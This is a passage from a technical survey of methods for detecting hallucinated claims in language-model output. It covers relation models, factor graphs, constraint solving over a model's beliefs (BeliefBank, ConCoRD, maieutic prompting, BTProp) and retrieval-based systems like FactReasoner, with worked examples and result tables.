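In its review of earlier work on calibration, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) reports that BERT and a close relative were better calibrated on NLI than older neural networks, but still imperfectly. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains a further problem with large language models. Suppose a model's evidence makes contradiction 70% likely for a certain kind of pair. To be right as often as possible, the model should answer "contradiction" every time, not 70% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the probability of that word towards 1, so the probability no longer measures the model's confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers has given better calibrated results in some tests.

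The error carries over into the posteriors. If the relation model assigns a probability of 0.99 to contradictions but is right about only nine in ten of them, the posterior for the 1950 claim in the earlier birth-year example drops from 0.52 to 0.49, and the claim fails.

Swapping the two texts should not affect whether they contradict each other. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) swapped the texts in pairs that language models had labelled as contradictions, and about a tenth of the pairs lost the label. A program can check both orders and keep only the contradictions found in both, which doubles the computation.

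*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) gave language models from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (word pieces) of text that always included the right evidence. Accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, which is a reason not to combine all the passages into one prompt. Splitting passages into single sentences is also a problem when the evidence for a claim is spread over several of them. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that relation models often score a sentence with part of the evidence hardly higher than an irrelevant one.

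A relation model may not solve the problem of reversed instructions. When Frias replaced the similarity check with a relation model, the AUROC was 0.83 on one set of instructions but 0.53 on a second, separately written set. The second estimate is rough because that set had only 40 items, but it gives no reason to trust a relation model on a new kind of text without testing it there.

### A small relation model against a large one

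Marinescu and colleagues compared two relation models inside the same graph. One was a small BERT-type model trained on fact-checking data, and the other was Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model that Meta released in 2024. Both labelled pairs from the 157 ChatGPT biographies, with Wikipedia passages as evidence. On average, each biography had 31 claims, 20 of which human annotators had marked as supported.

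| Links | Relation model | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim to its own passages | small | 12 | 5 | 12 | 0.66 |
| Each claim to its own passages | Llama | 13 | 1 | 16 | 0.70 |
| Every claim to every passage | small | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.53 |
| Every claim to every passage | Llama | 19 | 2 | 9 | 0.83 |

The choice of relation model made little difference when each claim was linked to at most three passages. When every claim was linked to every passage, replacing the small model with Llama raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.83. The extra links raised F1 by 0.13 with Llama, because they connected claims to supporting passages retrieved for other claims, but lowered it by 0.13 with the small model, which marked about half of all claims as contradicted.

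On a separate set of test pairs, the small model recognised contradictions fairly well but entailment poorly. Base rates probably explain why it still produced so many contradictions here. A model can rank real contradictions above other pairs and still mislabel enough unrelated pairs, when there are hundreds of them, to fill the graph with false contradictions.

When the evidence came from Google Search instead of Wikipedia, Llama made the opposite error, and the graph marked 24 claims per biography as supported, compared with the annotators' 20. Marinescu and colleagues attribute this to false entailments from noisier web pages. But some of the extra claims may be true, since the annotators used Wikipedia, which covers less than the web.

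### The cost of comparing every pair

Take a response with 25 claims. A search that returns three passages per claim gives 75 passages, and suppose 50 remain after removing duplicates.

| What the program compares | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with its own three passages | 25 × 3 | 75 |
| Every claim with every passage | 25 × 50 | 1,250 |
| Every passage with every other, in both orders | 50 × 49 | 2,450 |

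The full graph therefore needs about 3,700 comparisons. A response twice as long, with twice as many passages, needs about 15,000. The passage pairs require the most computation and are the easiest part to drop, since adding them left F1 unchanged with either relation model in the test on biographies. Most of the added links joined passages containing the same information.

A comparison can also take little compute. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a relation model with 435 million parameters, which takes less than a gigabyte of memory and processes each pair in a single pass. It splits the source into at most 31 pieces, so 25 claims need at most 775 passes. Each claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, with no joint inference. Small models make exhaustive comparison practical, but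 Marinescu and colleagues' small model did worst at it. The newer model was trained on five NLI datasets and may make fewer errors.

Most pruning methods predict which pairs will be neutral and skip them. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), which looks for the missing premises of arguments, first links statements with identical wording and sends only the unmatched ones to the relation model. A more general filter encodes each of the 25 claims and 50 passages once as a vector, compares the vectors with simple arithmetic, and sends only the closest matches for each claim to the relation model. Keeping five passages per claim leaves 125 comparisons instead of 1,250.

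Similarity is much better suited to filtering than to judging support. The filter only needs to find texts on the same subject, and it should keep a pair in which one text says "withhold" and the other says "administer" so that the relation model can detect the conflict. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking* found that similarity was better than specialised relation models at ranking evidence spread over several sentences. However, the filter may drop a relevant passage because its wording is unfamiliar. The graph then has no link for that passage, and inference cannot recover the evidence.

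Dropping neutral pairs after labelling doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, but it makes inference faster. In an example from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a graph of three claims and six passages has eight of the 18 possible links.

### Do the links carry information?

A graph detector might do well only because its claims or words are informative by themselves. Researchers can test this by comparing it with a version that ignores the links, or by damaging the links and checking whether it does worse.

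*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested similarity links on 5,767 answers that six language models had written from retrieved passages. Of these answers, 30% contained a hallucination. For each answer, a program linked the question, the passages and the answer's sentences wherever their cosine similarity was at least 0.4. It then computed five measures, such as the average number of passages linked to a sentence and the share of sentences connected to the question by some path. A simple classifier that combined the five measures had an AUROC of 0.556, slightly worse than the 0.589 achieved with coverage alone, the share of sentences linked to at least one passage.

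Shen attributes this to differences between models. A combined score built from the measures was higher for grounded answers in the three Llama 2 models, as it should be, but higher for hallucinated answers in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, added an unsupported step but got the top score because it closely followed the wording of the passages. Reversing the score for the second group of models raises the AUROC to 0.669, but this requires knowing which models to reverse.

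The reversal is uncertain because it disappeared at similarity thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, where grounded answers scored higher in all six models and the gap for most models was larger than at 0.4. GPT-4 also hallucinated so rarely that its test set would contain only about six hallucinated answers. It is safer to conclude that what similarity links show depends on both the threshold and the model.

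*Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (Landes, Herur and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its system, CalamrFlow, turns the source and the response into graphs of concepts and their roles, such as who did what to whom, and links matching concepts across the two. A neural network then classifies the response as a whole. On a medical test set, CalamrFlow reached an F1 of 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4o.

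Landes and colleagues then removed a growing share of the links, or reattached them to the wrong concepts. F1 fell steadily as links were removed, and fell less when they were only misplaced. This shows that the network uses the links, but not that it needs them, since a network trained only on intact graphs may fail on damaged ones just because they differ from its training data. In a second set of tests, which rebuilt the graphs in a controlled way, F1 fluctuated without declining steadily.

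The headline scores can also be misleading. On a third test set, HDM-Bench, CalamrFlow had an F1 of 85.0%, well above the next-best system's 73.6%, but its AUROC was only 0.53, barely better than chance. Because 76% of the responses in that set were hallucinated, flagging every response would have given an F1 of 86%.

CHARM, presented by Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, gives the cleanest test of whether links improve detection, although its graph contains no claims. Each node is a token, and the links are attention scores from the language model that wrote the answer, which measure how much the model drew on one token when processing another. They trained the detector with and without these links. The links raised AUROC from 70.8% to 75.4% on news summaries and from 80.6% to 81.7% on answers to maths problems.

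Removing the links also removed the attention scores, so part of the gain may come from the scores rather than the graph structure. Lookback Lens, an earlier method, only compares each token's attention to the prompt with its attention to the response so far. It reached 74.4% on the news summaries, one point below CHARM. On questions about documents, it reached 71.9% and CHARM reached 74.8%.

CHARM performed almost as well without most of its links. Raising the minimum attention score from 0.001 to 0.5 cut the average graph on the document questions from about 198,000 links to 1,100. AUPRC fell only from 40.1% to 38.4%, and memory use fell by a factor of 50.

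### Trained detectors and explicit probabilities

CalamrFlow and CHARM are graph neural networks. Each node starts with a vector that describes it, and each layer of the network updates the vector using the node's neighbours:

$$h_i^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j} M(h_i,h_j,e_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$, the sum runs over its neighbours $j$, and $e_{ij}$ describes the link between $i$ and $j$. $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ combines the messages with the node's own vector. Some versions use an average or maximum instead of a sum. After a few layers, a classifier turns the vectors into a score.

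Belief propagation also passes messages along links, but it computes them from the factors. A strong contradiction with a true passage always lowers a claim's probability, and anyone can read the factor's table, change a number and recompute the result. In a graph neural network, training determines $M$ and $U$, so a link has whatever effect reduced errors on the training examples.

A trained network can learn that its relation model predicts too many contradictions and give them less weight, whereas someone has to recalibrate the probabilities in a factor graph. But the network needs labelled examples, and what it learns may not carry over to other tasks. When Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on document questions and tested it on news summaries, its AUROC was 64.1%, compared with 75.4% when it was trained on summaries. Lookback Lens did better than CHARM on the same transfer, at 68.6%,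 but worse when trained on summaries and tested on questions.

Synthetic examples can replace human labels. *SiGHT* (Chen, Chiang and Peng, 2026) has a language model write plausible false answers from structured knowledge, then trains a network on graphs of the words in each text. The network has only about 30,000 parameters and takes a third of a second per answer, and its F1 was 47% higher in relative terms than that of earlier graph detectors. Sinha found that a detector that was perfect on swapped answers was useless on more realistic errors, so good results on synthetic data may not carry over to real errors. *SiGHT* reports competitive results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models produced naturally, so its synthetic errors seem closer to real ones than swapped answers are.

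CalamrFlow scores a whole response, and CHARM scores either tokens or a whole response. Neither defines a joint distribution over claims. A factor graph does, so it can give the probability that two claims are both true, and it can include a new rule, such as that a person has only one birth year, without retraining.

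## Checking a claim against the model's other beliefs

A program can test a claim without any source text or search engine by asking the model about related statements and checking whether the answers are consistent. Researchers call these answers the model's beliefs, meaning only that the model labels a statement as true when asked, usually with a confidence that the program can measure.

Comparing a claim with the model's other beliefs can expose an error if the model gets the related statements right. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering model that answers yes when asked whether sparrows are birds and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether sparrows have feet. Newer models make errors of this kind too. *Understanding Why Language Models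 Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions that ask which scientist fits a description. In one setup, 2.5% to 37% of answers were hallucinations, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

### Finding the most consistent labels

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes-or-no answers in a memory and changes those that clash badly with the rest. The researchers supplied the rules that define a clash, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a dog and a bird". Each answer and each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for going against it. A solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted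 MaxSAT.

In one of their examples, the model accepts that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence is 0.7 for plant, 0.9 for tree and 0.8 for vertebrate. Breaking the rule that a tree is a plant costs 0.8, and breaking the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate costs 1. There are eight possible sets of labels:

| Plant | Tree | Vertebrate | Penalties | Total |
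|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | plant–vertebrate rule 1 | 1.0 |
| true | true | false | vertebrate 0.8 | 0.8 |
| true | false | true | tree 0.9, plant–vertebrate rule 1 | 1.9 |
| true | false | false | tree 0.9, vertebrate 0.8 | 1.7 |
| false | true | true | plant 0.7, tree–plant rule 0.8 | 1.5 |
| false | true | false | plant 0.7, vertebrate 0.8, tree–plant rule 0.8 | 2.3 |
| false | false | true | plant 0.7, tree 0.9 | 1.6 |
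| false | false | false | all three answers | 2.4 |

The solver picks the second row and rejects "a pine is a vertebrate". With only the plant and vertebrate claims, it would have rejected "a pine is a plant", which has the lower confidence. The tree claim raises the penalty for rejecting the plant claim from 0.7 to at least 1.5.

Weighted MaxSAT finds the most probable assignment of a factor graph. If breaking a constraint of weight $w$ multiplies a row's weight by $e^{-w}$, the row with the lowest total penalty has the highest weight. The solver returns only labels, though, even when they are very uncertain. Here the winning row has about 25% of the total weight, and "a pine is a vertebrate" would still have a posterior probability of 0.53.

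Kassner and colleagues asked a model called Macaw about 85 animals and plants. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Constraint solving raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. The test favours the method because they labelled some facts by hand and derived the rest with the same kinds of rules they gave the solver.

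The solver also overturned the correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Macaw had answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Together, several weak rules linking these traits to cats outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat. Adding penalties treats each trait as separate evidence, even when the traits tend to occur together.

Kassner and colleagues also tried including Macaw's earlier answers as context for each new question. This raised F1 to 79.5% without the solver and to 86.6% with it, but it could also spread errors. After Macaw wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, including that answer as context led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

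### Estimating the rules with a relation model

Hand-made rules don't exist for most claims in a model's answers, so Mitchell and colleagues' system, ConCoRD, uses a relation model to estimate how answers are related. The language model proposes several answers to each question, and each answer becomes a variable in a factor graph. An answer with probability $p$ gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$ if true and 1 if false, and another factor allows only one true answer per question. For each pair of answers that the relation model links, a factor gives weight 1 to combinations that respect the relation and $1-q$ to those that break it, where $q$ is the relation's probability.

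In one example, the model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.8 for Georgia. The relation model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a contradiction between the two statements about Tbilisi. Choosing Tbilisi for both countries has a weight of 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia has a weight of 0.67 × 4 = 2.7, so the answer for Afghanistan changes to Kabul.

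A belief that entails many statements is at a disadvantage in such a graph, because a false consequence counts against it but true consequences don't count in its favour. Suppose a belief entails each of ten statements with probability $p = 0.9$, and nine of them are true. The pair factors favour rejecting the belief by ten to one. Mitchell and colleagues' correction gives full weight only when the belief and its consequence are both true, and $\sqrt{1-p}$ to the other combinations consistent with the entailment. The factors then favour the belief by 10,000 to one. The correction improved results across their tests, but it counts each true consequence as independent support.

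On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a Macaw model from 0.831 to 0.914. Replacing its estimated relations with the official hand-made rules in the same graph gave only 0.862. For questions about images, ConCoRD raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. But on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, F1 rose by less than two points for each of the three models tested, although the graph included a sentence about the answer from the correct document. ConCoRD can only choose among the answers that the model proposes, and even a perfect choice would have raised F1 by seven to nine points.

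### Asking for reasons on both sides

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the related statements itself. To judge a statement, they asked GPT-3 for reasons why it was true and reasons why it was false, then did the same for those reasons. One reason against "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek.

A branch of this tree must end in a reason that passes a negation test. The model has to call the reason true and its negation false, or the other way round. GPT-3 failed the test on "One is a number that comes before zero", because it also accepted that one comes after zero. A reason $E$ that passes gets the weight

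$$w_E=\frac{p(\text{true}\mid E)-p(\text{true}\mid\neg E)}{p(\text{true}\mid E)+p(\text{true}\mid\neg E)}$$

A reason gets a weight of 0.6 if the model assigns it a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2, but a weight of zero if the model assigns 0.8 to both. A small relation model finds entailments and contradictions among the reasons, and a MaxSAT solver labels each statement in the tree true or false.

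On a set of common-sense statements, this method was 72.5% accurate, compared with 61.4% for a majority vote over 20 sampled explanations. The second layer of reasons was important, since accuracy was 61.3% with one layer and 72.4% with three. Asking for reasons without specifying a side lowered accuracy to 68.4%.

Consistent reasons don't guarantee a correct answer. Human experts examined 50 questions that the system had answered wrongly in another dataset. For 42% of them, every reason the solver labelled as true was factual. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

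### Belief Tree Propagation

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and maieutic prompting return labels and treat the model's confidence as reliable. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a method called BTProp. It puts the claim at the root of a tree of related statements and computes the claim's posterior probability from the model's confidence in all of them.

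BTProp has three ways to generate statements:

- **Decomposition** splits a statement into its parts. One example in the paper is a sentence about the air pressure on Mount Everest and the freezing point of water there, which becomes one statement about each.
- **Premises** are reasons for or against a statement. For the freezing point, the model wrote reasons why low pressure has little effect on it.
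- **Correction** turns the statement into a question, such as what the freezing point on Everest is, and samples five answers. The model then rewrites the statement to agree with each answer.

BTProp first tries to decompose a statement. If the statement has only one part, the model chooses between premises and correction. Unlike maieutic prompting, BTProp has the model write reasons only for its own judgment of whether the statement is true or false. The tree has at most two layers below the root.

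For premises and corrections, a relation model compares each new statement with its parent in both directions. It discards the new statement if both results are neutral. Otherwise, the result determines how likely the new statement, or child, is to be true:

| Relation | Child is true if parent is true | Child is true if parent is false |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 1 | 0 |
| Parent entails child | 1 | 0.5 |
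| Child entails parent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0.5 |

In this transition table, 0.5 is the default for cases where the relation gives no information about whether the child is true. For example, if a parent is false, a statement it entails may still be true.

### Treating confidence as a noisy measurement

Each statement in the tree has a hidden truth value, true or false, and an observed score, the model's confidence. To get the score, the program asks "True or False?" and compares the probabilities of the two words. Hou and colleagues measured how scores relate to truth on 120 labelled biographies from a dataset called WikiBio. The result is the emission table, which gives the share of true and of false statements in each confidence range for GPT-3.5:

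| | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| False statements | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

GPT-3.5 was at least 90% confident in about a third of the false statements. If true and false statements are equally common, as BTProp assumes, a statement with a confidence of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.65/(0.65 + 0.32), or 0.67, of being true. Confidence scores in the middle ranges give almost no information about whether a statement is true. A confidence of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.38, slightly less than the 0.40 for a confidence of 0.5.

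The program then works upward from the bottom of the tree. For each statement $u$, it computes two numbers, $\beta_u(\text{true})$ and $\beta_u(\text{false})$. They are the probabilities of all the scores at and below $u$ if $u$ is true and if it is false. At the bottom of the tree, these numbers come straight from the emission table. Higher up, the rule for premises and corrections is

$$\beta_u(z)=p(S_u\mid Z_u=z)\prod_{v}\ \sum_{k}p(Z_v=k\mid Z_u=z)\,\beta_v(k)$$

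Here $S_u$ is the score of $u$, $Z_u$ is its hidden truth value, $v$ runs over the children of $u$, and $k$ is true or false. The first term comes from the emission table, and the probabilities inside the sum come from the transition table. At the root, the posterior is $\beta(\text{true})$ divided by the sum of $\beta(\text{true})$ and $\beta(\text{false})$. This is belief propagation on a tree, so the result is exact under the model's assumptions.

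Hou and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that a star's temperature depends on how much mass and energy it has. The claim is true, but the model gives it a confidence of only 0.1. Alone, it has a posterior of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.30), or 0.29. Suppose the tree adds a statement that the claim entails, with confidence 0.95, and one that contradicts it, with confidence 0.1:

| Evidence | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
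|---|---|---|
| The claim's own score, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Entailed statement, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 |
| Contradicting statement, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| Product | 0.0234 | 0.0306 |

The posterior rises to 0.43. A second entailed statement at 0.95 changes the products to 0.0152 and 0.0148, which gives a posterior of 0.51.

This claim would be rejected with fewer than three supporting answers, because each one is weak evidence. When the model's confidence in an entailed statement is 0.95, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by only 1.34, since false claims can have true consequences and the model is often confident in false statements. Rejecting an entailed statement is stronger evidence, and a confidence of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 0.57.

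### Parts of a sentence and competing corrections

Decomposition needs its own rule because the parts of a sentence are not independent. If the sentence is true, all its parts are true. If it is false, at least one part is false, and BTProp treats every combination of true and false parts that meets this condition as equally likely. A false sentence with three parts has seven such combinations.

Hou and colleagues show a tree for a false sentence about Adiele Afigbo, a Nigerian historian. GPT-3.5 assigned high confidence to the sentence and to each of its three parts, one of which gave the date of Afigbo's death. The correction step then produced three other dates. When Hou and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 about these dates directly, it assigned them confidences of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88, so four incompatible dates of death all received high confidence.

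BTProp normally skips this direct question. It gives every corrected statement a confidence of 1 and uses separate emission values of 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. A correction that contradicts its parent therefore contributes a factor of 0.2 if the parent is true and 0.5 if it is false. If the model's original confidence in the date was above 0.9, three such corrections lower the date's posterior from 0.67 to 0.12. If the sentence and its other two parts also scored above 0.9, and those parts had no children, the corrections also lower the posterior of the whole sentence from 0.86 to 0.44.

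This probably overstates the evidence. The tree has no links between the three new dates, so it allows all three to be true. If at most one can be true, and the four possible cases when the original date is wrong (one of the three new dates is right, or none is) are equally likely, the posterior for the original date is 0.38, not 0.12. The original date still fails, but by a much smaller margin. Adding links between the new dates would capture this constraint but create loops in the graph.

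### Results and what produced them

Hou and colleagues compared BTProp with the model's plain confidence and with SelfCheckGPT, which samples 20 more answers and checks whether they support the statement. The results below are for GPT-3.5, with false statements as the class to find:

| Test set | Measure | Plain confidence | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio (biographies) | AUROC | 73.1 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
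| | AUPRC | 85.7 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| FELM-Science | AUROC | 75.5 | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| | AUPRC | 37.2 | 45.7 | 52.3 |
| FactCheckGPT (mixed topics) | AUROC | 76.0 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| | AUPRC | 52.6 | 49.7 | 54.3 |

BTProp performed best on the two datasets with many scientific statements but lost to SelfCheckGPT on biographies, even though its emission table came from biographies. With Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model, both methods had an AUROC of 77.8 on FELM-Science, but BTProp had a higher AUPRC. The paper also reports F1 and accuracy, but with thresholds chosen on the test data. Maieutic prompting gives labels, so it has no AUROC. Its F1 on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5 was 27.2, compared with 56.5 for BTProp.

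The gains came mostly from correction, one of the three ways to generate statements. On FELM-Science, correction alone had an AUROC of 77.4, and combining all three methods added 1.7 points. Premises alone had an AUROC of 70.2 and decomposition alone 67.9, both worse than the 75.5 for plain confidence, which needs no tree. Correction samples several answers to the same question, which makes it the method most similar to SelfCheckGPT, and the two had the same AUROC.

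The paper doesn't explain why premises and decomposition did so badly alone, but the tables suggest two reasons. First, sorting confidence scores into five ranges discards most of their ranking, so 0.91 and 0.99 become identical even though the second may be much more reliable. Second, splitting a sentence can reinforce an error. If the model assigns high confidence to a false sentence, it will often assign high confidence to the parts too, and three parts above 0.9 raise the sentence's posterior from 0.67 to 0.86.

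BTProp's posteriors shouldn't be read as calibrated probabilities, because it assumes that half of all statements are false. On FELM-Science, a nearly random detector had an AUPRC of 17.2, so only about one statement in six there is false. Starting with a five-sixths probability of being true would raise the posterior of a claim with a confidence of 0.1 and no children from 0.29 to 0.67. Changing the starting probability at the root doesn't affect the ranking or AUROC, but would change many verdicts at a cutoff of one half.

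BTProp also needs many more queries than plain confidence, and the number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Hou and colleagues argue that the improvement justifies the time, because SelfCheckGPT's performance levelled off as they gave it more samples. But their comparison covers only the two datasets on which BTProp performed best.

### When related beliefs share an error

BTProp assumes that errors in the model's confidence are sporadic, so that when one answer is wrong, most of the related answers are right. This assumption holds in the star example but not for a misconception.

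A model might have learned that the fictional chemist Elena Varga was born in 1921, when the correct year is 1920. The claim "Varga was born in 1921" entails that she turned 18 in 1939, 30 in 1951 and 37 in 1958. A competent model will accept all three statements, because it works them out from the same wrong year. If it gives each a confidence of 0.95, BTProp raises the claim's posterior from 0.67 to 0.83. The posterior should have stayed at 0.67, because the model's confidence in these statements adds no information about when Varga was born.

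Premises make this worse. A premise that entails the claim multiplies its odds by 1.52 if the model's confidence in the premise is 0.95:

| Accepted premises | Posterior of the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

BTProp prompts the model only for reasons that support its existing judgment of a claim, so these reasons can raise the probability of a false claim to 0.94. Prompting for reasons both for and against the claim, as in maieutic prompting, makes this less likely, but it doesn't help if the model also judges the good reasons against its view to be false.

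The emission table doesn't correct for this. It records how often the model is confident in a false statement, but BTProp treats each score as a separate draw. To represent a shared error, the graph would need another variable, such as "the model has the wrong birth year", linked to every score that depends on it. BTProp has no such variable, and without the correct answers it would be hard to identify which of the model's answers share a source.

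Shared errors are probably a larger problem with current models than with the models Hou and colleagues tested. Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeated a larger share of their errors in every sample. They also tested the kind of question BTProp uses, in which the model judges whether an answer is true. Across four models and two sets of questions, AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 for errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.53 and 0.75 for repeated errors. The model's judgement therefore gives more information about repeated errors than semantic entropy, which scored near chance, but often still gives little. The tests covered only judgements of the answers themselves, and judgements of related statements might work better or worse.

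### Testing whether a belief is stable

Several papers from 2026 examine how well a model's belief holds up when tested against the surrounding text or the model's other beliefs. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. This consistency did not make the answers robust to misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, which cut accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

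Xu and colleagues then measured whether the model also knew related facts. They gave each question about eight neighbouring facts with known answers and computed the score

$$S=p^{*}\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{1/m}$$

where $p^{*}$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and $p_i$ is the same share for neighbour $i$. If the model always answers the main question correctly and its shares for three neighbours are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.69. In a test with simulated peers, accuracy for the same Qwen3 model fell by 18% in the third of questions with the highest scores and by 29% in the third with the lowest. Three other models showed the same pattern.

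This supports the idea that related knowledge contains information that repeated answers don't. But the score can't yet detect unsupported claims, because computing it requires the correct answers. Xu and colleagues also compared only questions that the model almost always answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether related knowledge separates true claims from misconceptions.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) test a belief against the other statements that the model does not reject. They define the belief's stability as the share of those statements under which it keeps enough support. A model might give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but not reject "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris, because "Oslo is in Sweden"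 conflicts with it. The method does not need correct answers for the statements being tested, but it does use labelled statements to train the classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

Across 12 models and three subjects, a belief's own probability typically predicted less than half of the variation in stability. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did. The model's other beliefs therefore add some information beyond the belief's own probability. But stability measures resistance to change, and a misconception that fits everything else the model accepts could be very stable.

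Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, give the most direct comparison with ordinary repeated sampling. Their score, C3, measures how much a model's answers change when a harmless sentence comes before the question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, the prompt might include the remark that an artist can release an EP in any year of a career. Averaged over 16 models, C3 had higher AUROCs than self-consistency on all six test sets:

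| Test set | Self-consistency | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

The gains on the other two sets were 0.079 for common-sense questions and 0.035 for code. On biographies, however, C3 had a lower AUPRC than self-consistency for finding incorrect output (0.701 against 0.731), so its advantage in detecting hallucinations there is uncertain.

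C3 and self-consistency both had their lowest AUROC on statistics. On many statistics questions, the models gave the same wrong answer across contexts, which Wu and colleagues attribute to misconceptions that the models share. Changing the context helps when the model is guessing, but not when it is consistently wrong.

### Asking a second model

A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats, if its own errors are different. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

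They then trained small classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that used Qwen's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825. A classifier that used the activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed the same answers reached 0.813. Combining the two gave 0.845, so the smaller model's activity contained information that Qwen's did not. With Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, the combination reached 0.879.

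Models are not fully independent, though. Dies and colleagues found that different models tend to have unusually stable or unstable beliefs about the same statements, even after allowing for how strongly each model holds them. The median correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.31, and may partly result from measuring all the models the same way. Wu and colleagues' results for statistics also suggest that some misconceptions are common to many models.

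In a tree like BTProp's, a second model could score the related statements while the first model writes them. A wrong birth year would then count as support only if it appeared in both models. Hou and colleagues did not test this design, which would need a separate emission table for the second model and a link between the two models' scores to account for errors the models share.

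## Weighing claims against retrieved evidence

If a language model has learned the wrong birth year for someone, its related claims will often contain the same error. Text from an encyclopedia or a search engine can expose the error because it comes from outside the model. But retrieved passages can disagree or be wrong, and several may repeat one original report.

FactReasoner, which Marinescu and colleagues developed at IBM, handles these problems with a factor graph that includes the passages as well as the claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the same graph to decide which claims to correct.

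### Priors, factors and links

Each variable has a prior, which is a factor on that variable alone. A claim has a 0.5 prior probability of being true, because the method assumes nothing about the response. A passage has a 0.99 prior probability of being true, because the method assumes the knowledge source is reliable.

A relation model then labels pairs of texts. If it predicts entailment or contradiction with probability $p$, the graph gets one of these factors:

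| Passage | Claim | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| true | false | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| false | true | $p$ | $p$ |
| false | false | $p$ | $p$ |

The last two rows are equal, so a false passage gives no information about the claim. Two passages can also be equivalent, meaning each entails the other. The factor for equivalence has weight $p$ if both passages have the same truth value and $1-p$ if they differ.

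FactReasoner has three versions:

- The first links each claim only to the passages that a search returned for it, at most three from Wikipedia or five from Google.
- The second pools the passages for all claims, removes duplicates, and compares every claim with every passage.
- The third also compares the passages with each other.

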